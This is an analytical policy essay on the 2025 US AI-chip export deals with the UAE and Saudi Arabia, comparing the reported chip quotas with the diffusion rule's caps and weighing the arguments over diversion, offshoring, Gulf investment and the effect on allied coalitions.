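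The worldwide licence requirement also stayed in the regulations. An exporter could ship H100s to Poland without a licence in the summer of 2025 only because BIS had chosen not to enforce it. BIS could not ignore the requirement altogether, because the diffusion rule had created it by rewriting the older provision that required licences for chips going to China and the Gulf. The rule had replaced that provision's list of countries with the whole world. BIS therefore kept requiring licences for the destinations that had needed them before January, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and did not enforce the provision for most other countries.

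## May 2025: what the UAE and Saudi Arabia were promised and what they offered in return

BIS still required a licence to export AI chips to the Gulf, so Trump could offer approval when he arrived in Riyadh on 13 May 2025. Over the next three days, his administration backed plans for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the UAE that would need hundreds of thousands of US chips, and perhaps millions. The two countries pledged to invest a total of $2 trillion in the United States, though the UAE had already promised most of that in March.

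The best-known number in the deals, 500,000 chips a year for the UAE, came from unnamed people who spoke to reporters during the talks, and it does not appear in the US government's announcements. Those announcements covered a data-centre campus, security and investment, while companies supplied the sizes and dates of particular projects. The chips still needed export licences. The first permits for the UAE, in October, included no chips for G42, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025). The Commerce Department confirmed approvals for G42 and the Saudi company Humain only in November, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

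### The Abu Dhabi campus and the reported quota

On 15 May Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus on 10 square miles and run it with several American companies, starting with a 1-gigawatt phase. The department called the project the largest AI campus outside the United States. It expected American cloud companies to use the site to serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area with nearly half the world's population.

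The department also said the computing power would go to "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres. Neither he nor the department gave a figure for the number of chips. *UAE chip deal* (Combs, 2025) quotes a source familiar with the UAE's plans as saying only that "approved UAE entities will have access to the chips they need".

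Two days earlier, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) had reported the numbers for Bloomberg in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*. According to their report, the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027, with one-fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE. Bloomberg's sources warned that the terms could still change. Freifeld's Reuters report, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*, gave the same annual total and split, based on two unnamed sources. Those sources added that the arrangement might last until 2030, and the report named Microsoft and Oracle as examples of American companies that might take a share.

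Two news agencies reported matching figures, which is good evidence that a draft with those terms existed, although they may have spoken to the same people. The match does not show that the two governments signed the draft. MEED's *US Gulf AI deals usher new era* noted that many outlets had expected Nvidia to commit to 500,000 chips a year, and that the Abu Dhabi announcements were less detailed than those in Riyadh.

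*AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), nevertheless treated the quota as settled. It described a "guaranteed import quota" of 500,000 chips a year belonging to G42, which would keep 20% and pass on the rest. In the Bloomberg and Reuters reports, the American companies had their own share. The difference affects who would control the hardware. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that G42 would own the whole cluster while American companies had an exclusive right to rent their part of it. In that case, the US government might worry that a single national project could end up with all the chips on the site.

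### Stargate UAE

Six companies announced the first project for the campus on 22 May. According to their joint release, published by SoftBank as *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 would build a 1-gigawatt cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, Cisco would provide networking and security, and SoftBank, the Japanese investor, would also take part. The partners expected to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. OpenAI had already used the name Stargate for the large American data-centre programme it launched in January.

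OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presented the project as the first partnership in "OpenAI for Countries", a programme to help governments build their own AI capacity. It described the programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". Ten months after Altman had called for a coalition of countries with shared values, his company was using similar language about a project in a federation of monarchies. OpenAI did not mention any political condition that the UAE had to meet.

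The research group Epoch AI tracks the site through satellite images and company statements. According to its *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, last updated on 18 November 2026, the site was still under construction, with the first 200 megawatts due that December and the full gigawatt around the start of 2028. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. An American company may therefore use chips that count as G42's, so the reported division between G42 and American firms does not show who benefits from the computing power.

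### What the UAE offered

The UAE's most specific promise was matching investment. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) that the UAE had committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". Building a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi would therefore require funding or building at least as much in the United States.

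On social media, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, described a larger obligation than the White House did. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* quotes him as saying that the UAE "will fund the build-out" of equivalent American infrastructure, which sounds as if the UAE would pay for all of it. Under the White House wording, the UAE could perhaps meet its commitment by buying a minority stake in a data centre funded mostly by other investors.

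The White House gave no deadline and did not say whether existing projects would count towards the UAE's commitment. MGX, an Emirati investment fund, had already put money into the American Stargate programme. Patel and his co-authors noted that G42's cloud business was also using a 10-megawatt data centre in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State. If these projects counted, the UAE had already begun to meet its commitment.

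Epoch AI estimates that the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion, including the chips. At that price, matching the whole 5-gigawatt campus in the United States would cost about $190 billion, roughly a seventh of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE had said it would invest over ten years. MEED's lower estimate of $50 billion for the campus uses average construction costs per megawatt, which would cover little of the cost of the chips.

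The UAE made that larger pledge in March, when Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, its national security adviser and the president's brother, visited Washington. He had come partly to press for easier access to Nvidia's chips, and Hawkins and her colleagues reported that the pledge helped his case. The White House wrote in its May fact sheet that the AI agreement "supports" the $1.4 trillion commitment, but it did not publish a formula tying a number of chips to a sum of money.

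There are good reasons to doubt the total. *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* reported in March that the plan included items already made public, and identified an aluminium smelter as a new pledge. In May the White House listed a $4 billion Emirati smelter in Oklahoma, apparently the same project, among the deals Trump had secured in Abu Dhabi. The largest figure on that list, $181 billion, was what an Amazon cloud project was expected to contribute to the UAE's own digital economy.

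The UAE's direct investment in the United States stood at $35 billion in 2023, according to the White House. To invest $1.4 trillion in ten years, the country would have to put in four times that amount every year. The comparison is a little unfair, because direct investment leaves out most of the shares and bonds that Gulf sovereign funds hold. Even so, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, had reason to call such headline numbers "often flimsier than they appear" in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* (2025). They warned against trading large quantities of chips for investments that might never happen.

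IEEE ComSoc also describes a $2 billion Emirati investment in a cryptocurrency company as part of the UAE's "charm offensive". The UAE made the investment with cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial, a business linked to Trump. The White House and the Commerce Department did not mention the investment in their accounts of the AI agreement.

The UAE also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States, to prevent diversion, and to work with US officials on "know-your-customer" checks, which establish who is renting computing power. On 28 May, its ambassador in Washington wrote that approved Emirati organisations would handle American technology in a "Regulated Technology Environment", following physical and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef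 Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

### Saudi Arabia: company orders and a $600 billion pledge

Saudi Arabia's deals were mainly between companies. The official document, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), contains no chip quota, no promise to match Saudi data centres with American ones, and no commitment on chip diversion. The closest thing to a matching investment was a plan by DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, to spend $20 billion on AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States.

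The main buyer was Humain, a new AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. NVIDIA (2025) announced that Humain would start with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Over five years, it would build data centres with up to 500 megawatts of capacity and "several hundred thousand" Nvidia chips. The government's Saudi Data and AI Authority would install up to 5,000 more.

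AMD (2025), Nvidia's main American competitor, announced a plan of similar size. It and Humain would invest up to $10 billion in another 500 megawatts over five years, in a network of sites from Saudi Arabia to the United States. AMD did not say how much would be in each country, and it warned investors that export rules and licensing, among other things, could change the outcome. AMD later reported that its first systems with Humain had gone live and that the companies planned to reach 1 gigawatt by 2030.

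The third large agreement was with Amazon. In Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption*, the two companies said they would invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia, with servers, cloud services and training, on top of the $5.3 billion Amazon was already spending on data centres in the kingdom. Amazon did not say how many chips were involved. American money was thus going into Saudi Arabia, as well as Saudi money into the United States.

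The $600 billion pledge combined several kinds of transaction. The deals for which the White House gave a value add up to at most $283 billion, less than half the total. An arms agreement worth nearly $142 billion made up half of that $283 billion. The deals also included $14.2 billion of gas turbines and other energy equipment, and $4.8 billion of Boeing aircraft. Such purchases bring revenue to American companies, but they are not investments in the United States. Five American companies and DataVolt were to invest another $80 billion in technology "in both countries", but the White House did not say how much would go to each.

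Saudi direct investment in the United States was $9.5 billion in 2023, less than a sixtieth of the pledge. The White House gave no deadline for the investment, so the Saudi promise was vaguer than the UAE's, although the kingdom's chip orders were more precise.

### How the promises compare with the country cap

G42's reported share was 100,000 chips a year, or 300,000 from 2025 to 2027. Bloomberg's sources put the total computing power of those chips at between 1 million and 1.5 million H100-equivalents. One Emirati company therefore stood to receive 20 to 30 times the diffusion rule's standard cap of 50,000 for an entire country, such as Poland.

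The estimate depends on which chips G42 would buy. By the diffusion rule's measure, a B200 equals about 2.3 H100s and a GB300 about 3.8. If G42 bought only B200s, its 300,000 chips would equal about 680,000 H100s, or 14 times the country cap. If it bought only GB300s, they would equal 1.15 million, or 23 times the cap. To reach 1.5 million, G42 would need some chips more powerful than the GB300, which the reported terms would have allowed because they covered the most advanced chips on the market each year. Because the quota was counted in chips, the computing power it allowed would have grown as chips improved, whereas the country cap would not have grown.

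| | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the country cap |
|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Humain's first 18,000 GB300s | 70,000 | 1.4 |
| Approved national operator under the diffusion rule, 2027 | 320,000 | 6.4 |
| G42's reported share, to 2027 | 1 to 1.5 million | 20 to 30 |
| Campus filled with 2.5 million B200s | 5.7 million | 114 |

Bloomberg's sources said G42 would get about four times as much as the diffusion rule would have let it buy. They seem to have meant the 2027 allowance for an approved national operator, since G42's reported share is three to five times that amount.

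Both comparisons are legitimate, but the second is closer to G42's position because the operator's allowance also depended on security promises. A Polish company could have applied for the same allowance as G42, so "20 to 30 caps" exaggerates the difference in treatment between G42 and a well-prepared Polish operator. By the time of the Gulf deals, Poland faced no cap at all. The US government had changed its view of how many chips it could safely send to a Gulf company.

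Comparing the full quota of 500,000 chips a year with the country cap is more misleading, because four-fifths of those chips were for American operators, which the country cap would not have covered. Their limit in the UAE would have been 7% of their own AI computing power. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that the largest companies could each have installed more than 320,000 H100-equivalents there by 2027. Based on Bloomberg's estimate for G42, the full quota would come to between 5 million and 7.5 million H100-equivalents, or 100 to 150 times the country cap.

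The reported American share, between 4 million and 6 million H100-equivalents, would still probably have broken the rule. If four American companies had each placed 500,000 in the UAE, they would have filled only half of the lower figure, yet each would have needed more than 7 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay within the 7% limit. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimated that the rule could have allowed "many hundreds of thousands of chips" into the Gulf in total. The reported UAE quota alone was 1.5 million chips in three years.

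If G42 owned the chips in Stargate UAE, the diffusion rule would probably have counted them as G42's, even if OpenAI used them. Epoch AI expects the finished project to hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than G42's entire reported share of the quota. Under that counting, some of the chips would have to come out of the American companies' share.

Humain's first order was smaller, at about 1.4 times the country cap. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy judged it big enough for serious commercial work but no threat to the American lead. Humain's later plans were for "several hundred thousand" chips. Even 200,000 GB300s, a low reading of that figure, would be about 15 times the cap, though over five years rather than the cap's three.

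### The size of a 5-gigawatt campus

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, calculated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million B200s. That allows 2 kilowatts per chip, about half for the B200 itself and the rest for other server parts, networking, cooling and electrical losses. At 500,000 chips a year, the UAE would need five years to fill the campus, which would fit the possible extension to 2030 that Freifeld reported. The campus could eventually hold more computing power, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

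Combs reported that Heim thought the campus was bigger than all the other major AI infrastructure announcements up to then. The largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus, in Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI owned and which had about 200,000 high-end chips. The Abu Dhabi campus would hold more than 12 times as many chips, and they would be newer, but it was still a plan without a completion date. American companies also had ambitious plans, and xAI intended to install up to a million of Nvidia's GB200 chips at its site.

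One of the largest projects announced in Europe was a 1.4-gigawatt data centre in France, just over a quarter the size of the Abu Dhabi campus. Its backers were the French AI company Mistral and the Emirati investor MGX. The gap was wider for Poland, a smaller ally. G42's reported allowance for a single year was 20 times Poland's entire stock of advanced AI chips.

### What the governments did not disclose

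The governments announced the agreement in summaries, which left its main controls unclear. The Commerce Department reserved the campus for American hyperscalers and "approved" cloud providers, but did not say who would approve them or on what grounds. It also did not say how the American companies would divide their share, or which customers could rent the chips remotely from other countries. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether Chinese companies would be allowed to train models in Emirati data centres.

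A Chinese company that rented a cluster in Abu Dhabi could use the chips without smuggling them out. Patel and his co-authors, who favoured the deals, expected US and Emirati officials to work out rules for checking customers before the chips came into service. They acknowledged that such checks can fail. TSMC, for example, had unknowingly made most of the processors in Huawei's AI chips, because the orders came through another company, Sophgo.

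Al Otaiba promised audits but did not say who would choose the auditors, how often they would visit or what they could examine. Sacks thought inspection would be simple because someone could visit a data centre and "count the server racks". Patel and his co-authors agreed that physical inspections were necessary, because anyone with access to a chip can make its software report a false location. Counting racks can show whether the chips are still there, but not who has been using them over the internet.

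Neither government announced a penalty for breaking the rules, but the United States could still respond by withholding future licences. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy regarded this as its strongest tool, since AI chips need replacing after three to five years. The Gulf states would also have leverage once the data centres were running. Just Security suggested that they could freeze their payments, return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips. Months later, after the administration had set out its wider AI export policy, *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, still found significant gaps in governance and oversight.

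The UAE's ambassador compared the AI arrangements with his country's civilian nuclear programme. The US and the UAE had published their 2009 nuclear agreement, in which the UAE gave up uranium enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. For the AI arrangements, the public had only press releases and the ambassador's statement to show what the UAE had promised.

These contain no human rights condition like the one the diffusion rule had set for national operators. BIS could still weigh human rights in each licence application, but the US government announced no promise on the subject from the UAE or Saudi Arabia in May.

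## The 2025 argument over selling access to non-democracies

Some people in Washington protested the lack of a human rights condition, but officials, legislators and analysts argued mostly about China, who would control the computing power, and what the United States would get in return. They discussed the effect on allies less often, but their objections still matter to allies because some would apply as much to a data centre in Warsaw or Seoul as to one in Abu Dhabi.

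### The administration's case

David Sacks, who led the public defence of the deals, measured success in the AI race by market share. In January, The National (2026) reported his view that if the entire world was using Chinese technology in five years, one could assume China had won. By that measure, the United States gains whenever a Gulf company installs American chips, whoever uses them. Sacks argued in May 2025 that the sales would "cement American technology as the global standard", as Matthew Eitel reported for CEPA. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that they would "help lock in the American tech stack in the region", according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). The stack is the set of chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together, and a customer who has built on one stack finds it expensive to move to another.

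Sacks also presented the deals as a way to keep China out. A week after the trip, in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, he said that rejecting the Gulf states would drive them "into the arms of China" and create "a Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. He accused the Biden administration of doing almost everything in its power to alienate those states. On social media he said the question was whether China wished it had made the deals itself, and that of course it did.

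His financial argument was that the Gulf should be "the piggy bank for US AI" rather than for China's, and that matching investment would bring part of the money to American data centres. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, explained the reasoning more fully in CFR's *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025). American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in 2025, but slow permits and a shortage of grid connections limited what they could build at home. The Gulf had capital, energy and accommodating regulators. Patel and colleagues accepted this argument and concluded that the deals would increase the computing power available to the United States.

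Sacks answered worries about control by saying that most of the computing power would be "owned & operated by American cloud companies". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, added that the government would authorise a data centre only if it worked with approved operators, such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is the administration's best answer to its critics, but the public terms support only the claim that American companies will operate the data centres. If G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI thinks likely, American companies will operate that site without owning the hardware.

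The heads of the companies that stood to gain from the deals agreed with Sacks. Sam Altman, who a year earlier had called for a coalition based on shared values, told him the deals were "an extremely smart thing for you all to do", according to The Hill's *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race* (2025).

On 23 July the administration made the same reasoning general policy in its AI Action Plan, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces with comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Under the plan, the United States would export its full AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", because failing to meet their demand would be an "unforced error" that sent them to America's rivals. The plan mentions "shared values" in a passage on international bodies, but for exports it mentions only American security requirements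 and standards, which non-democracies can also meet.

### Could China have supplied the chips?

Sacks's warning about Huawei can be checked against production figures from the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified to Congress on 12 June that Huawei could make only 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as expecting "most or all" of them to go to companies within China. Just Security used higher public estimates of about 200,000 chips in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. Even 400,000 would have been fewer than the UAE alone was reportedly going to receive each year.

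| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei's typical offer to a foreign buyer, mid-2025 | Low thousands |
| Planned Huawei project in Malaysia | 3,000 |
| Humain's first Nvidia order | 18,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2025, Kessler's estimate | 200,000 at most |
| Huawei's output in 2025, higher public estimate | 400,000 |
| Reported UAE quota, each year | 500,000 |
| Demand within China, 2025 | More than 1 million |

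Chip counts understate the difference, because US officials and Huawei itself thought the Ascend line was a generation or more behind Nvidia's. By July, Huawei had offered its older 910B chip to possible customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). It was not ready to export the better 910C, so it offered remote access to a system in China instead. No deal had been finalised. The Emirati organisations it approached had shown no interest, although one person described talks with the Saudi Data and AI Authority as advanced.

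Buyers also faced a legal risk. In May the Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could break US export rules. It removed that phrase after China protested but kept its warning about penalties.

Kessler's estimate left out 2.9 million dies for the 910B that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. A die is a bare piece of silicon that becomes a usable chip only after a manufacturer packages it with memory. If Huawei could have finished a fifth of these dies, it would have had more chips than the UAE's reported annual quota. But to export them, it would have had to take them from Chinese customers who were already short of chips.

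China therefore could not have matched the American offer in 2025 without leaving its own AI companies short of chips. Seven Democratic members of Congress, Warner, Coons and colleagues (2025), made this point the day after the Abu Dhabi announcement, saying that China "makes fewer chips as a nation than these deals offer". They also predicted that China "will not" fill the gap. But Kessler himself warned against "a false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and catching up.

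Administration officials drew opposite conclusions from the same numbers, according to the Bloomberg report. Supporters of the deals wanted to move quickly, before Huawei could win customers with small orders and supply them in bulk later. Others thought an offer of a few thousand outdated chips showed that the United States had time to insist on stricter security. The record up to then favours the second group, because after nearly two years of American licensing, Huawei had still not completed a chip deal in the Gulf. The supporters could be right only about later years, depending on how fast Chinese production grew and how hard customers found it to switch.

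The broader claim, that the deals would shut China out of the Middle East, was weaker still. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, argued in *Can Trump's AI diplomacy succeed, or is it doomed to fail?* that American chips, however many, would not persuade the Gulf states to separate from China. Their imports from China had nearly tripled since 2010, while those from the United States had barely grown. By his figures, Chinese firms supplied over half of the UAE's imports of higher-end graphics chips, by value, in 2023. That figure may be misleading, because trade statistics often record where a board was assembled rather than who designed its processor.

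His other evidence is stronger. G42's sale of its Chinese holdings reassured Washington in 2024, but the buyer was another Emirati state firm overseen by the same member of the royal family, so the assets stayed under much the same control. Saudi organisations were still working with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the UAE's main platform for government services ran on the cloud of Tencent, also a Chinese company. The United States could win the market for the most advanced chips and still leave China with much of the Gulf's other technology business.

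### What the critics objected to

Janet Egan, a senior fellow at CNAS, objected to the partners because they were not democracies. Asked in Chow's *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports*, in *Time*, about which country should lead in perhaps the most transformative technology ever, she said, "I would not want that to be a non-democratic authoritarian regime". She also thought that AI chips "should not be bargaining chips for broader trade deals", because the United States might give up a lasting lead for a short-term gain.

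Egan did not oppose exports in principle. When CNAS published a report on computing power that July, she said that the United States could not "rely solely on restrictions" and should build trusted partnerships around the world (CNAS 2025). Her objection to the Gulf deals depends on their scale and on who is in charge. Hosting Microsoft's servers would hardly make the UAE a leader in AI, but it might become one if G42 used its reported share of up to 1.5 million H100-equivalents to train its own models. Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar distinction in a *Foreign Policy* article, reproduced by LCRS Politica as *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*. They wrote that unlimited exports would leave the technology "at the whims of autocratic regimes" with sophisticated surveillance systems.

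Winter-Levy's main concern was offshoring. He told Chow that a large share of American computing power could end up in states able to "wield leverage over U.S. foreign policy". Companies would go there for cheap energy and light regulation, and he told The Hill that their competitors would then feel pressure to follow. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, saw a precedent in flat screens, solar panels and semiconductors, which foreign governments had subsidised American companies to make abroad. In Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), he asked how much control the United States would have over servers "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". Just Security added the political objection that companies able to build in the Gulf would press less hard for faster permits in the United States.

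The UAE's promise of matching investment was meant to answer this objection. It would do so if the UAE kept the promise and the money paid for data centres that nobody would otherwise have built. It would be a weaker answer if American investors would have funded the same sites, or if a lack of electricity, rather than money, was limiting construction.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party focused on diversion. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" and said he had raised concerns about G42 the year before. On 15 May, members of the committee introduced the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would require advanced chips to report their location and manufacturers to disclose any diversion they learned of.

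Sacks replied that the problem was "easily addressed", since a server rack was not like "diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion and that one of his latest systems weighed nearly two tons. Two months later the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced processors into China in three months, a finding cited in Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). This refutes Huang's general claim, though it does not show that any chips had leaked from the Gulf. A rack's weight also does not stop a Chinese company from renting it over the internet, and Froman wrote that there was ample evidence that Chinese firms had used shell companies to do this in Southeast Asia.

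In a letter to Lutnick on 27 June, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar praised the UAE agreement and proposed conditions for it. He wrote that no large American cloud company should keep more than 49% of its advanced computing power overseas, and that no single country without a US defence treaty should host more than 10% of the world's computing power for training frontier models. He also wrote that partners "must choose sides", which meant the UAE would have to stop investing in Chinese AI and semiconductors.

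These limits resemble those that the abandoned diffusion rule would have placed on American cloud companies. Moolenaar's version would have treated allies better, because it exempted every treaty ally from the limit on a single country, including the 21 in the diffusion rule's middle tier. But he also wanted all frontier models to be trained in the United States, with no exception for allies.

Eight Senate Democrats, among them Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, complained that the deals would take chips from American companies. Their letter of 19 May to Lutnick and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state (Senate Democrats (2025)), cited a warning from Nvidia that its newest chips were sold out until the end of 2025. If supply was fixed in the short run, sending chips to Riyadh meant a longer wait for other buyers, and the senators expected start-ups to wait longest. They overstated the loss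 by treating all the chips as lost to American companies. Those companies were to receive four-fifths of the UAE's reported quota, so the largest of them would have lost little except the choice of location, though start-ups would have had more reason to complain.

The senators also asked for guardrails on human rights, called the Gulf's investment promises "illusory", and suggested that the real gains were going to Trump through his family's cryptocurrency business. Their argument about supply went furthest in Congress. In October 2025 the Senate added an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have put American buyers ahead of those in China and other "countries of concern like the UAE", as the Senate Banking Committee (2026) puts it, but Congress left the amendment out of the final act.

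These critics had little in common besides their opposition to the terms. Only Egan's objection was about democracy. The risk of diversion depends on a country's ties to China and the quality of its enforcement, which was also the suspected reason for Poland's place in the middle tier. The arguments about offshoring and scarce chips were for putting the United States ahead of every other country. A senator who wants American start-ups served first has as much reason to delay an order from Estonia as one from Abu Dhabi. Allied governments that hoped for better treatment than the Gulf could not assume that opponents of the Gulf deals would support it.

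### Anthropic and Gulf money

Anthropic was the exception among leading AI companies. It had publicly supported the diffusion rule and, according to Just Security, called for keeping chips in democratic countries. In July, its need for capital made that position harder to maintain.

On 20 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message, which *Wired* obtained, that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, quotes his estimate that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to offer. Amodei wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without this money. He admitted that the investment would enrich "dictators", and added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits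 compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared the message with his earlier statement that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. Anthropic had previously turned down Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar.

Amodei wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment". A shareholder without voting rights receives part of the profits, while a government with a large data centre on its territory can use it, inspect it or threaten to switch it off. Someone can therefore consistently oppose building data centres in non-democracies and accept investment from them. But the investment would still reward the same governments, and a company that expects to need more of their money has a reason to avoid offending them.

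The message also illustrates a general problem with coalitions. Amodei thought refusing Gulf money was right in principle but too expensive for one company while its rivals accepted it. An allied government faces the same problem when it gives up trade with China for a common cause and another country gains by not committing to that cause.

### The argument that the deals harmed the coalition

Several commentators made parts of this argument in 2025. Put together, it runs as follows:

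1. Belonging to a technology coalition costs a government something. The Netherlands gives up sales when it restricts ASML's exports to China, and Lithuania suffered Chinese trade retaliation over Taiwan.
2. Governments accept such costs partly because members receive benefits that outsiders do not. In the coalitions that Altman and Amodei proposed, the main benefit was access to advanced AI.
3. If the United States grants access according to the size of an investment, a rich autocracy can obtain as much as a loyal democracy, or more.
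4. Shared values then earn a country nothing in the way of access.
5. Members have less reason to bear the costs, so some of them will do less for the group.

A government contributes as long as the extra access and other benefits it gets from membership are worth more than what it gives up. Selling access to outsiders shrinks the extra access, perhaps to nothing, but doesn't affect the other benefits. The argument therefore implies that allies will hold back on burdensome measures they were already unsure about, not that they will leave.

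Just Security warned that countries in Southeast Asia might copy the Gulf by making overtures to both the United States and China and waiting for a better offer. A government that has already committed to one side cannot credibly do that, so a loyal ally could end up with less bargaining power than an undecided country.

American controls on China cannot work without the allies' help, since the Netherlands and Japan make much of the equipment for manufacturing chips. The Action Plan called on allies to adopt US controls and "not backfill", meaning their companies should not sell China what American companies may not. It recommended that the United States respond to backfilling with tariffs and its claim to jurisdiction over foreign goods. Chatham House found little in the plan to reward allies and thought it treated the rest of the world as a market. The Atlantic Council headed its comment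 on the plan's international side "all sticks, few carrots". Emily Kilcrease of CNAS wanted incentives such as faster licensing, because controls that reach into other countries are the hardest to enforce and the easiest to evade.

### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that allies had not lost anything. After May 2025, companies in Poland, Japan and Germany could buy the most powerful chips without a licence, and their governments did not have to invest anything in return. The UAE had to promise matching investment and security measures and then wait for licences. On this view, the United States imposed these conditions only on countries that already lacked unrestricted access, so allies still had a considerable advantage.

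This correctly describes mid-2025, and it shows that the third step above was not true of every buyer. But countries were exempt from licensing because they were absent from older lists of concern, not because of shared values, so Malaysia had the same freedom as Denmark. The exemption was also insecure. By July the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to require licences for Malaysia and for Thailand, a treaty ally. Winter-Levy thought that the administration might use chips to extract concessions in tariff talks, which it was also holding with allies, and Just Security warned Europe not to assume that it would always have unrestricted access. Freedom from licensing also does not give a buyer priority when chips are scarce.

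Defenders of the deals could add that the Biden administration's diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, had slighted far more democracies. It put Poland, Estonia, Portugal and India under the same standard cap as the UAE, and Trump's officials removed that cap. Allies who took the Gulf deals as a sign that shared values counted for little could already have drawn that lesson from the rule. This weakens any claim that the deals broke with a policy of favouring democracies. But the caps never took effect, and all 18 countries that the rule exempted were democracies, whereas the Gulf deals offered two monarchies more chips than most democracies planned to buy.

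Another reply is that alliances have always rested on interests. Poland wants American troops because of Russia, and Japan has its own reasons to keep advanced technology from the Chinese army. Neither would abandon the United States because Abu Dhabi had bought a data centre. This is persuasive about defence treaties but less so about export controls, because an ally can keep its treaty and quietly decline to give up another billion dollars of sales to China. If this is right, the coalition is held together by fear of Russia and China. It may last a long time, but it is not the values-based coalition that Altman and Amodei had described, and its members have no reason to exclude a useful autocracy.

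### What evidence would test it

The premise that democracies should get better terms than autocracies is a value judgment, while the other premises are factual.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access depended on investment | Approved quantities that rise with the sums invested | Large approvals for poorer countries with good security |
| The Gulf's gain was the allies' loss | Longer waits for European and Asian buyers once Gulf shipments began | Unchanged deliveries to allies |
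| Allies did less for the group | Allies refusing to match new US controls on China, or loosening their own | Continued alignment at real cost |
| The Gulf deals were the reason | Allied officials citing the deals when they explained such decisions | Officials citing tariffs or other disputes instead |

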